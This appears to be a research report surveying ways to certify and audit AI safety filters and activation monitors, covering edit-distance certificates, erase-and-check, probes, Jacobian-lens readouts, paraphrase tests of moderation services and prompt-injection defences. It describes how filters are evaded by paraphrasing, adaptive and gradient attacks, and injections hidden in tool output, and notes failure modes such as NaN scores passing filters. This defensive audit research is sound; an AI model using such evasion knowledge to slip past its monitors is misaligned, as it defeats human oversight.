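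*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses a Lipschitz constant instead. Applying it inside the network requires a distance between sequences of vectors that may differ in length. The paper takes the smallest total over all ways of aligning the two sequences, where each matched pair adds the distance between its vectors and each unmatched vector adds its norm. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a limit G on how much one character edit can change the margin m, so the decision is safe for at least m/G edits, rounded down.

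They trained networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1. These are the results for the version that certified the most texts at two edits on each dataset:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Correct for every 1-edit variant | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 (short review sentences) | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
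| IMDB (film reviews) | 69.57% | 61.00% | 28.73% | 6.80% |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% |

The third column comes from running the network on every one-edit variant, which proves whether any single edit changes the classification. On AG-News this took 29 seconds per text, compared with about 0.01 seconds for the Lipschitz certificate. An auditor who can wait would get a stronger result by testing every variant. This is impractical for two edits, because a text with 85,686 one-edit variants has roughly 3.7 billion two-edit variants.

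Obtaining the certificates lowers accuracy. In a separate comparison on SST-2, networks with ordinary training were 86% to 89% accurate but had no certified texts. With the Lipschitz limit, accuracy fell to between 63% and 67%, while a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 55.7%. Short texts were also harder to certify, which is a disadvantage for filters that screen short prompts.

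All these networks have a single convolutional layer and read one character at a time. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that extending the method to transformers would require a Lipschitz constant for the tokenizer, which groups characters into tokens, and a bound for attention.

### Deleting tokens and checking what remains

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies a safety filter without using derivatives or distances. The attacker adds tokens to a harmful prompt to get it past the filter. The defence, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the full prompt and on many shortened versions, each with different tokens deleted. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

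If the attacker added no more tokens than erase-and-check can delete, one of the deletions restores the original prompt. If the filter flags the original, erase-and-check blocks the altered prompt, regardless of which tokens the attacker added.

The cost depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a 50-token prompt and at most 20 deletions, the number of checks is:

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Checks needed |
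|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 811 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 114 trillion |

The procedure's accuracy on harmful prompts with added tokens is at least the original filter's accuracy on the same prompts without them. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, that minimum was 92% on a standard set of harmful prompts. With DistilBERT, a smaller model trained for the task, it was 100%. These figures don't change with the number of added tokens, as long as the procedure can delete that many, but they apply only to that set of prompts.

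Each additional check is another chance to block a harmless prompt by mistake. If every check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts and 811 would block nearly all of them. In practice the errors overlap, and Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts. With up to 20 deletions from the end, erase-and-check passed 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. Deletion can still turn a harmless question into a suspicious one, as when removing "a Python process" from "How can I kill a Python process?" leaves "How can I kill?"

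To reduce computation, Kumar and colleagues also checked only a random 30% of the shortened prompts, and this detected more than 90% of the harmful prompts altered by one known attack. Another version uses gradients to choose which tokens to delete. Both versions lose the guarantee because they may never try the deletion that restores the original prompt.

### The embedding gap

Other methods prove that a filter gives the same decision throughout a region of embedding space that is meant to represent a set of sentences. The region may leave out some of those sentences or include others with a different meaning, a mismatch that *NLP Verification* (2024) calls the embedding gap.

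Suppose a filter turns each prompt into two numbers. A harmful request is at (0, 0), and two paraphrases of it are at (3, 0) and (1, 2). A proof for the ball of radius 1 around the request covers neither paraphrase. A ball of radius 3 covers both, but it also contains a harmless question at (−1, −1), which the filter would then have to block. The smallest box around the three requests excludes that question, but it includes the corner (3, 2), where another harmless question could be.

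Both the size and the shape of the region therefore matter. *NLP Verification* compares the volumes of verified regions and attributes its improvement partly to a better choice of size and partly to a more precise shape. It recommends reporting the gap alongside the proof. An auditor can estimate the gap by taking sentences not used to build the region and counting how many paraphrases and how many sentences with other meanings fall inside it.

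The gap also makes failed proofs hard to interpret. Kezins and colleagues found points in a filter's hidden space that it misclassified, but could not turn them back into prompts. An auditor can't tell whether any text reaches such a point, and so whether an attacker could use it.

### Declaring a list of edits

An auditor can close the gap by listing the edits and computing the embedding of each one. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, proposes this for systems that find documents by comparing the embedding of a query with the embedding of each document. The auditor declares two finite lists of edits for each text, and each list has its own radius:

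- **R_inv** is the largest distance that any meaning-preserving edit moves the embedding. Such edits include synonyms and harmless typing errors.
- **R_sig** is the smallest distance that any meaning-changing edit moves it. Such edits include negations, different names and different quantities.

All the embeddings have length 1, so a move of at most R_inv can change a query's similarity to any document by at most R_inv. If the similarity is more than R_inv from the threshold, none of the listed meaning-preserving edits can flip the decision. This certificate holds even when R_inv is larger than R_sig. Comparing the two radii tests whether the embedding responds more to changes in meaning than to changes in wording.

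Koomullil had a language model write 25 meaning-preserving and 15 meaning-changing edits for each text, and three other models checked them. R_sig was larger than R_inv for the following shares of texts:

| Embedding model | 209 short questions | 64 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 29.7% | 100% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 19.6% | 98.4% |

For most short questions, at least one paraphrase moved the embedding at least as far as some change of meaning did. Koomullil attributes this to the embeddings of short questions mostly reflecting surface wording. A negation changes a word or two, while a paraphrase may rearrange the whole question. With the first model, changes to spacing, capitals or punctuation moved short questions less than a swapped name did in 96.7% of cases, while heavy paraphrases moved them less than a single changed detail, such as a date, in 45.0%. If R_inv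 is at least as large as R_sig, no ball around a short question can include all its listed paraphrases and exclude all the changes of meaning.

The results also depend on the length of the lists, because adding edits can only increase R_inv and reduce R_sig. A paragraph that passes with 40 edits might fail with 41. Koomullil's tests concerned document retrieval. For a safety filter, the similarity bound would add little, because an auditor with a finite list of edits can run the filter on each edited text and see which edits change the decision.

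### Why the provable sets stay narrow

Someone who asks "How do I pick a lock?" could instead ask "What is the way to open a lock without its key?" The second question has five more words, so word-for-word substitution cannot produce it from the first. It is also 26 characters longer, so producing it takes at least 26 character edits, and the certificates above cover only one or two. No deletion turns it back into the first question. A declared list would include it only if the auditor had thought of it.

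Kumar and colleagues point out that people trying to get past a filter don't need to hide their changes from human readers, so they have no reason to limit themselves to typos and synonyms.

Widening the set of changes a filter must ignore soon forces it to treat different meanings alike. Jia and colleagues considered making a classifier ignore substitutions completely by giving similar words the same embedding. But each word resembles the next in a long chain, and every word in the chain would need the same embedding. This would have merged 19,122 of their 50,000 words into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so the classifier could no longer tell many favourable reviews from unfavourable ones.

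Defenses that delete parts of a prompt before checking it have the same problem. Erase-and-check would have to test every continuous passage of a prompt to cover any amount of text added before and after a request. A 400-token prompt has 80,200 of these passages, which might be feasible to test with a small filter. But the procedure would then block a news report for quoting a threat, because the quotation on its own is one of the passages it checks.

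## Sensitivity analysis and formal checks applied to safety filters

Certificates for text cover only narrow sets of edits, because nobody has found a practical way to define all the prompts close in meaning to a given one. Kezins and colleagues instead work in the filter's last hidden layer, where each prompt is a single vector and harmful prompts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. They try to prove that the filter blocks every vector in a harmful region.

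### Certifying a box of activations

The last step of each filter they studied is linear, with the score z = w·x + b. If a box limits each activation xᵢ to the range from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest score in the box is

z_min = b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)

Interval propagation gives a lower bound on the filter's score over a box of inputs. For a single linear score, the bound is exact because one corner of the box reaches it. If the filter blocks that corner, it blocks everything in the box; otherwise, the corner is a counterexample. The calculation takes one pass over the weights.

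Suppose w = (1, −2), b = 0.5 and the threshold is a probability of 0.8. Two harmful prompts have activations (1, 0) and (2, 0.5). Both score 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82, so the filter blocks them. But the smallest box around them also contains the corner (1, 0.5), where the score is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62, so the box fails the check.

To fit the data more closely, Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes to align with the directions along which the harmful activations vary most, which they find with a singular value decomposition. They rotate the weights in the same way, which leaves every score unchanged. In the toy example, the rotated box shrinks to the line between the two points. The score is 1.5 all along this line, so the box passes. Unlike the singular vectors of a Jacobian, these describe the spread of the data rather than the classifier's response.

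Rotation can't remove every empty corner when there are many dimensions. A box in 20 dimensions has more than a million corners, so 10,000 prompts would leave at least 99% of them empty. The worst corner also scores much lower than real prompts do. Suppose a filter has 4,096 independent activations, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. The scores of real prompts then have a standard deviation of about 0.37, but the worst corner scores about 41 points below the average, or about 110 standard deviations, so the box would fail at almost any threshold.

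### Why every box failed

Kezins and colleagues trained three filters from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They built the harmful regions from 10,000 toxic exchanges in ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech. In some tests they drew a single box around all the activations, and in others they grouped them into clusters and drew a box around each cluster.

Each filter had two thresholds, both chosen on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test records. The optimal threshold gives the best balance between missed harm and false alarms. The pessimistic threshold is the lowest score of any harmful test record, so the filter catches all 100.

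| Filter | Optimal threshold | Pessimistic threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

Every box configuration contained a failing point, for all three filters and at both thresholds. To check whether the failures occurred only in parts of the boxes that contain no real exchanges, Kezins and colleagues ran the filters on the exchanges they had used to build the boxes. Several harmful exchanges scored below the thresholds, some far below (last column). The researchers conclude that the failed proofs reflect real misclassifications.

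This is convincing for the single boxes, but it also makes the proof unnecessary. A box drawn around all 10,000 points must fail if the filter misclassifies any of them. Running the filter on the 10,000 exchanges reveals the same failure and, unlike the worst corner, identifies the text responsible. The evidence is weaker with several boxes, because clustering can leave outliers outside every box, and the low-scoring exchanges may be among them. A more informative test would draw boxes only around exchanges that the filter catches. A failure would then point to a weakness that none of the known exchanges had exposed, although it could still be in an empty corner.

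The low scores also show the risk of choosing a threshold from 100 examples. If the examples are a random sample, about one in 101 new harmful exchanges will score below the lowest of them, or roughly 100 misses among 10,000.

Even a successful proof for Llama-3.1-8B, the largest filter, would have covered only a minority of harmful activations. Its single box contained 23% of those held out for testing, and using several boxes raised this to 28% at most. GPT-2's single box contained 83%, but it also included many harmless activations. Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the three filters, so high accuracy doesn't make a filter's harmful region easy to enclose.

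### What the mixture percentages measure

Kezins and colleagues also described the harmful activations with a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted combination of bell-shaped clusters. If a cluster has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, its scores have mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The share of the cluster above the cut-off c = ln(τ/(1 − τ)) is therefore

Φ((w·μ + b − c)/√(wᵀΣw))

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The weighted average of these shares gives the filter's coverage of the mixture:

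| Filter | Mixture coverage, optimal threshold | Mixture coverage, pessimistic threshold | Harmful test records caught, optimal threshold | Harmless test records blocked, optimal / pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 100% | 86 of 100 | 6 / 59 |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% | 85 of 100 | 25 / 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% | 100 of 100 | 3 / 3 |

Kezins and colleagues call these results probabilistic certificates, but the results are statistical estimates as this report uses the term. Coverage of 90% leaves a tenth of the modelled harm unblocked.

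The percentages also depend on how well the mixture fits. BERT's mixture has one cluster, with a full covariance matrix. A standard fit gives this cluster the same average score and variance as the 10,000 real exchanges, so the 55% is the share of a bell curve with that average and variance that lies above the threshold. The auditor could instead count how many of the 10,000 scores are above the threshold, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve or any other distribution.

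The test records suggest that the shape matters. BERT caught 86 of 100 harmful records, which would almost never happen if the true share were 55%. Llama-3.1-8B caught all 100, although its mixture coverage was 80%. Either the mixtures fit badly or the test records differ from the 10,000 exchanges.

For Llama-3.1-8B, Kezins and colleagues could not fit full covariance matrices to several clusters, so they ignored correlations between activations. This can make the estimate too high or too low. If two activations each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the variance of their sum is 3.8 and the variance of their difference is 0.2. Ignoring the correlation gives a variance of 2 for both.

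BERT's 100% is rounded, since at least one known harmful exchange scored 0.070, below the pessimistic threshold of 0.13. That threshold also blocks 59 of the 100 harmless test records instead of 6.

Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that their regions represent only the harms in their sample, which covered only toxicity. The certificates don't cover prompts about weapons, self-harm or private data. Their proofs also cover only the final layer, so a certified box would guarantee that the filter blocks any prompt whose activations land inside it, but would not identify which prompts produce those activations.

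### How the Jacobian lens turns activations into words

Derivatives can also help an auditor interpret a hidden layer. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026 to show which words a language model's activations make available for its later output. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, use it to test whether a model's activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before the model answers:

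1. For each layer, compute the Jacobian of the final layer's activations with respect to that layer's activations. Average it over 100 ordinary texts and over pairs of positions in each text.
2. Run a new prompt through the model and multiply each layer's activations at the last position by the averaged Jacobian for that layer.
3. Normalize the result and apply the model's output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.
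4. Keep the 100 highest-scoring tokens and count those on a fixed list of words about refusal, risk and illegality.
5. Add the counts for all layers.

Prosvirnin and colleagues compare the totals for 313 harmful requests with those for harmless requests that contain alarming words. They use the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request has a higher total than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

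*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026) estimates the averaged Jacobian J without computing every entry. The method draws a random vector c and uses backpropagation to compute g = Jᵀc. Because the entries of c are independent with variance 1, the average of gcᵀ approaches Jᵀ over many draws. Mosafer used eight random vectors with 100 texts, so the estimate depends partly on which vectors were drawn.

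### How well the readouts detect harm

Mosafer applied a similar procedure to language models before and after the training that makes them follow instructions and refuse harmful requests:

| Model | AUC before training | AUC after training |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.697 | 0.581 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.485 | 0.467 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.665 | 0.564 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.530 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.954 |
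| Gemma-2-9B | 0.582 | 0.965 |

The readout separates the two kinds of request well in the largest trained models and poorly in the smallest. The preprint leaves some other results blank, and its figures need independent replication.

The lens is also unstable in small models. In early tests, refitting it to the same model with different random draws gave AUCs from 0.479 to 0.828, so an auditor could have judged the method either useless or effective. In the final experiments, the standard deviation between fits was 0.109 for the smallest trained model and 0.018 for the trained 1.5B model. The AUC also moved by as much as 0.37 when Mosafer kept only a random half of the word list. Mosafer recommends fitting the lens several times and comparing models instead of relying on a single value.

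A readout can also fail to reflect a change in behaviour. When Mosafer trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to refuse, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 5% to 96%, while the readout's AUC fell from 0.728 to 0.541. This was a single training run, and the fall in AUC did not hold reliably when the word list changed, but there was no sign that the readout had improved.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested the lens on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document or web page for a model to process. They trained a probe on the lens readouts and measured how well it separated 2,000 injected prompts from 1,000 harmless ones. They then separated the attacks that the model obeyed from those that failed. These are the AUCs, along with those of Attention Tracker, a method that measures how much attention shifts from the user's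 instruction to the untrusted text:

| Model | Lens, all attacks | Lens, failed attacks | Lens, successful attacks | Attention Tracker, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.811 | 0.850 | 0.753 | 0.949 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.711 | 0.788 | 0.519 | 0.887 |

The lens did worst on successful attacks, the ones a defender most needs to catch, and on Gemma it detected them barely better than guessing. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy to detect from the readout and easy for the model to reject, while a subtler one may leave a weaker trace and influence the answer more. They tested two models and one prompt format. Their lens probe also used activations from the model's response, so it could not block an attack before the model began to answer.

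### Amplification did not explain detection

Mosafer also measured how strongly the lens carries a particular direction towards the output. Let d be the unit vector pointing from the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones, and let U be the output matrix. The amplification at a layer is

A = ‖UJd‖/median ‖UJv‖

where the median is over 64 random unit vectors v. Like a singular value, ‖UJd‖ measures how much a matrix stretches a direction, but here the auditor chooses the direction in advance. An amplification of 1 means that the lens stretches the harm direction no more than a typical random one.

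Among the four smallest models after training, those with more amplification tended to detect harm less well. The 135M model had the highest peak amplification (2.79) and an AUC of 0.581, while the 1.5B model had the lowest peak amplification (1.35) and the best AUC, 0.790. Within each of these models, amplification and AUC were at most weakly correlated across layers.

To test for a causal link, Mosafer pushed activations along the harm direction and measured the AUC again. At the layer of the trained 1.5B model where amplification peaked, pushing towards harm lowered the AUC from 0.787 to 0.761, and pushing the other way raised it to 0.807. Across layers, the correlation between the effect of pushing and amplification was −0.47 in the trained model and close to zero in the same model before training. Mosafer concludes that the amplification profile is descriptive, not causal. An auditor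 therefore can't use it to identify the layers that detection depends on.

### Why a readout does not measure robustness

The AUCs above measure performance on prompts as written. A monitor could rank every test prompt correctly and still classify one differently after a small rewording. Mosafer also found that attackers who know about such a monitor can often evade it.

Averaging the Jacobian hides the sensitivity of individual prompts. Suppose an output equals x₁x₂, and x₂ is 1 in half of the calibration texts and −1 in the rest. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages to zero. The averaged Jacobian therefore shows no effect of x₁, although changing x₁ by one unit changes the output by one unit in every text.

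Using each prompt's own Jacobian would avoid this problem, but the auditor would still have a derivative at only one point. The readout is also a list of words, so it has no margin to compare with a bound on how far the attacker can move the score.

The monitor's score is a step function, like the one Goodfellow used against CLEVER. The word count changes only when a listed word enters or leaves the top 100, so its gradient is zero at almost every activation, even when the verdict is close to changing.

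### Testing moderation filters with paraphrases

An auditor without access to a filter's activations can still change its input and compare the decisions. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, did this with four commercial moderation services: OpenAI's Moderation API, Perspective API, Google Cloud Natural Language and Clarifai. They changed comments from Wikipedia discussions and Reddit by translating them into German and back and, separately, by having GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase them.

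Most decisions stayed the same after the translation. Paraphrasing had a much larger effect, and three of the four services changed their decision from unsafe to safe for most of the Reddit comments they had originally flagged. After paraphrasing, OpenAI's service flagged only 35% of the comments it had flagged before. Google's service was the exception, with about as many changes from safe to unsafe as from unsafe to safe.

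Some of these changes were correct, because a paraphrase can remove the harm. Achara and Chhabra checked 300 paraphrases of harmful comments by hand and found that 35 had become harmless, including 16 of the 100 from Reddit. If that sample is representative, harmless paraphrases account for at most 16 percentage points of the 65-point drop for OpenAI's service. Roughly half of the comments it had flagged would then have passed after paraphrasing while still being harmful.

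Each of those comments is a counterexample to robustness. The comments that stayed flagged are much weaker evidence for robustness, because the study tried one paraphrase of each and a user can try many. The study also tested one version of OpenAI's service, text-moderation-007, and the results may not apply to later versions.

The study's summary measure can understate instability because it is the absolute difference between the shares of texts that a service flags before and after the change. If ten comments change from unsafe to safe and ten others change from safe to unsafe, the measure is zero, although twenty decisions changed. An audit should therefore report how many individual decisions change in each direction.

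A filter may also read text the user didn't write. Some systems retrieve documents and add them to the model's input, and *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) examines how guardrails behave in these systems. It defines a guardrail built from a language model as a stochastic classifier, so the same text can receive different labels on different runs.

### How rounding affects activation probes

Even a filter without deliberate randomness may not always compute the same score for the same input. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers. Because the processor rounds after each addition, the activations differ slightly. Shorter number formats round more coarsely, which can make these differences larger.

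*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether changing the batch size or number format changes a probe's verdicts. The study used 768 probes on three language models, with three batch sizes and three number formats. For probes that read the end of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and 0.076% of individual verdicts changed. With 32-bit numbers and only the batch size varying, none of the 201,960 verdicts changed.

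Probes that read the model's answer were less stable, mainly because the answer itself changed. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format, a different batch size led to a different token in 25% of cases by the twentieth generated token. At that position, 2.76% of all verdicts changed across the configurations tested:

| Generated text in the two runs | Verdicts that changed at token 20 |
|---|---|
| Same at every position checked | 0.15% |
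| Different | 12.87% |

Accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points because most of the verdict changes cancelled out. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts example by example, which would also fix the problem with Achara and Chhabra's measure.

These results are reassuring for ordinary use, but the probes classified film reviews and spam, not harmful requests. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they classify harder cases with smaller margins.

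A certificate's margin has to cover rounding differences between the auditor's computer and the server. In bfloat16, changing the batch size typically moved the activations of the two larger models by about 1% of their length. For a linear probe with a weight vector of length 0.1 and activations of length 100, a 1% move could change the score by up to 0.1, and a larger move could change it more.

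One configuration failed completely because Gemma-3-4B produced numbers too large for the 16-bit format float16. Most of the stored activations became "not a number" (NaN), a special value that marks an invalid result. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, NaN never counts as greater than a threshold, so a filter that blocks only scores above the threshold would let through every prompt whose score is NaN.

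### No end-to-end spectral audit of a deployed filter

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe research that informed the probes Google now uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over all the tokens dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. Some of their new designs use the highest-scoring tokens instead. Their best probes performed about as well as a language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But they acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

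These probes would be harder to certify than the final layers that Kezins and colleagues analysed. The new designs pass each token's activations through a small ReLU network before scoring them, so the score is no longer linear. Kramár and colleagues also recommend sending uncertain cases to a language model. To certify a blocked prompt from the probe alone, an auditor would need to prove that the prompt's score stays above the uncertain range. Otherwise, the proof would have to cover the language model too.

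As of October 2026, no published audit appears to combine a spectral analysis of a deployed safety filter with an end-to-end certificate. Kezins and colleagues give exact proofs only for the last layer of filters they trained themselves. Erase-and-check covers the whole path from prompt to decision, but only for added tokens, and it does not use spectral analysis.

A theorem by Zhang and colleagues relates two spectral measures for any classifier that turns logits into probabilities with softmax. The top eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix is at most

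2 · max pₖ(1 − pₖ) · σ₁²

where pₖ is the probability of class k and σ₁ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian. For the two-logit filter from earlier, with gradients (3, 0) and (4, 5), the bound is 22.5 when both probabilities are 1/2. The actual eigenvalue is 6.5. Both measures still describe only a single input.

The analysis still lacks a bound on the transformer between the prompt and the last layer. The earlier bound of about 100 million, for just two attention layers, is far too loose to certify robustness to replacing even one word.

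Singular values from a sample of prompts can't fill the gap, because they give only lower bounds. Kezins and colleagues describe a fuller end-to-end analysis as an open problem.

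## Testing whether an audit has missed exploitable directions

Without an end-to-end certificate, an auditor has to test for failures. If every test passes, what the auditor has learned depends on how they chose the tests.

### What a run of passed tests establishes

Suppose an auditor draws n inputs independently from some distribution, and a share p of that distribution flips the decision. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when

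p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n tests drawn at random from a distribution all pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate under that distribution is below about 3/n, or about 0.3% for 1,000 tests.

The bound does not limit how often an attacker who chooses inputs will succeed. Suppose a filter has 1,000 inputs and a linear score, and an attacker can move an input twice its distance from the decision boundary. Every direction within 60 degrees of the shortest route to the boundary is exploitable, but these make up only about 10⁻⁶⁴ of all directions. The attacker can find one of them by computing a single gradient, while an auditor who tried a billion random directions would almost certainly see no failures and could correctly report a failure rate below three in a billion.

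Testing everywhere is also impractical. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.5 has 1/2¹⁰⁰ the volume of a ball of radius 1, so covering the larger ball takes at least 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ smaller ones. Testing one point in each would take about 40 trillion years at a billion tests per second.

Even a complete covering does not prove robustness by itself, because the decision could flip between the tested points. It does if the auditor also has a proven Lipschitz constant L for the margin. If the smallest margin at any tested point is m, and every reachable input lies within h of a tested point, then the margin at every reachable input is at least m − Lh, which is positive whenever h < m/L.

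Both conditions matter. A filter with one input between 0 and 1 might be tested at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with a margin of 1 each time. Every possible input is then within 0.05 of a tested input.

- If the auditor has proved that L is at most 15, the margin can't fall below 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the filter is robust everywhere in the range.
- If the best proven bound is 30, the margin could drop to −0.5 halfway between two tests. The auditor needs a finer grid, and 17 evenly spaced tests would be enough.
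- If 15 is only the steepest slope the auditor has measured, no grid is fine enough, because a score can be flat at every tested point and still plunge between two of them.

With 100 inputs, the same spacing takes 11¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁰⁴ tests. The middle of each cell is also 0.5 from the nearest test instead of 0.05, so the proof would work only for L below 2.

### Checks on a sensitivity audit

Testing is more useful for catching particular mistakes. A sensitivity audit predicts how far away the boundary is and which directions are harmless, and a tester can try to refute both. The score 1 + 0.1x₁ − x₂² from earlier sections is a good trial case. At the origin, the derivatives predict a boundary 10 away along x₁ and rank x₂ as harmless, but the nearest boundary point is about 0.999 away.

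The tester compares the linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary with the distance to the nearest input they can find that actually flips the decision. The search for that input has to cover other directions as well as the predicted one. In the trial case, moving along −x₁ reaches the boundary at exactly the predicted distance of 10, so a tester who checked only that line would find perfect agreement. A search in all directions finds a flip at about 1, which refutes the prediction. If the search finds nothing closer than predicted, the estimate could still be wrong, because the search may have missed a closer flip.

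**A tester can search inside the subspace that the audit ranked as harmless.** The tester runs an ordinary attack but removes the part of each step that lies along the top-ranked directions. In the trial case, this leaves the x₂ axis. An attack that starts at the origin never moves because the gradient there is zero, while one that starts at x₂ = 0.1 follows a slope of −0.2 outwards and crosses the boundary at x₂ = 1, so the tester needs several random starting points. For a filter with one score, any success in this subspace comes from changes in slope that the audit could not have detected. Johnson and Rim's experiment was a milder version of this check, because they deleted directions from finished attacks instead of searching without them.

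Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, makes a related argument about defences that compare a model's activations with a reference set of harmless ones. A defence that intervenes only when the activations leave that set can't stop an attack that keeps them inside it. This is close to a restatement of how such defences work, and Mitra has since reported coding errors that leave the paper's experimental results unsupported. But the argument doesn't depend on the experiments, and a tester can use it to decide where to search.

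**Varying the step size** tests whether the score is linear along a direction. If it is, the change in score divided by the step length stays constant. Along x₂ in the trial case, steps of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 give ratios of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so the sensitivity measured at 0.01 doesn't predict the effect of a step of 1. If a staircase function is applied to the classifier's input, the smallest steps may not change the score at all, while longer ones reveal the slope. A constant ratio is evidence that the score is close to linear, but only along that line and at the lengths tested.

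**Search without gradients.** When a gradient-free search finds closer failures than a gradient attack, the gradients were misleading, either because they were masked or because the attack got stuck. Roy and colleagues' attacks on S-DeepONet are an example. Usually the gradient attack finds closer failures because it has more information, but that doesn't rule out masking that defeats both methods. Gradient-free searches also need many queries when there are many input dimensions, so a failed search with few queries is weak evidence that no closer failures exist.

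The true distance to the decision boundary lies between a certified lower bound and the size of the smallest successful attack. In the trial case, the curvature bound certifies 0.951 and an attack succeeds at 0.999, a gap of about 5%. The audit's estimate of 10 is outside this range and therefore wrong, as is the estimate of 1.15 from sampled gradients in the version with 3,072 inputs. An estimate below 0.951 would be too cautious. If an attack succeeds inside the certified radius, there is an error in the proof, the code or the arithmetic. A wide range is inconclusive because either the proof or the attack may be weak.

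### Attack packages and adaptive attacks

Researchers who test image classifiers usually begin with a fixed package of attacks. AutoAttack, which several of the studies above used, contains four. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and optimise different objectives. The third searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary, and the fourth alters square patches of the image without using gradients. The classifier counts as robust on an image only if it withstands all four.

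The fixed settings make results from different papers comparable. RobustBench, the public ranking of image classifiers, applies AutoAttack under fixed rules, such as a change of at most 8/255 to any pixel value on CIFAR-10. Its rules generally exclude classifiers that make random choices, have zero gradients or run an optimization loop for each input, because standard attacks work poorly against them. When someone finds a stronger attack on a listed classifier, the ranking can also show the lower accuracy.

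An adaptive attack, built around the specific defence, can reduce accuracy far more than an attack package does, as it did for Boytsov and colleagues' randomised ensemble. A package therefore gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, so a low result is conclusive but a better attack could still overturn a high one.

### An attack that missed the route to failure

Adaptive attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) reports such a case for agents, which are language models that use tools to read emails or web pages. Attackers hide instructions in that material. Russinovich compares a model's activations when it follows hidden instructions with those when it resists them, and uses the difference to find a direction. The defence subtracts a fixed multiple of this direction from the activations of all text that a tool returns, then restores the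 activations to their original length.

Russinovich tested two kinds of failure on the model gpt-oss-20b. In a hijack, the agent takes an action the attacker chose. In parameter manipulation, it takes the action the user wanted but with a detail the attacker chose, such as a different recipient.

| Attack | Kind of failure | Successes against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of texts that had worked in a public contest | Hijack | 0 of 2,052 |
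| Up to 24 wordings per sample, without gradients | Hijack | 3 of 18 |
| Up to 24 wordings per sample, without gradients | Parameter manipulation | 13 of 18 |
| Gradients, with a rebuilt copy of the direction | Hijack | 0 of 12 |
| Gradients, with the exact direction | Hijack | 2 of 52 |
| Gradients, with the exact direction | Parameter manipulation | 1 of 52 |

Russinovich gives 95% intervals that reach 0.2% for the contest texts and 24% for the 12 gradient attacks, so the first zero is more informative than the second. It is still weaker evidence than its interval suggests, because the contestants wrote their texts to beat other models and only 128 of the 2,052 attempts succeeded without the defence. The defence stopped all 128, which by the 3/n rule limits its failure rate on texts of that kind to about 2%.

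In the parameter manipulation tests, trying different wordings defeated the defence on 13 of 18 samples. An attacker with gradients and full knowledge of the direction succeeded on 1 of 52, and the unoptimized text also worked on that sample. An attacker with full knowledge could also try different wordings, so 1 in 52 can't be the worst-case success rate.

Russinovich found a likely reason. The gradient attack tried to make the model take the manipulated action immediately, but in all 306 real failures Russinovich examined, the model reasoned before acting. Russinovich concludes, "We do not report this as white-box robustness," meaning robustness against an attacker who can see inside the model.

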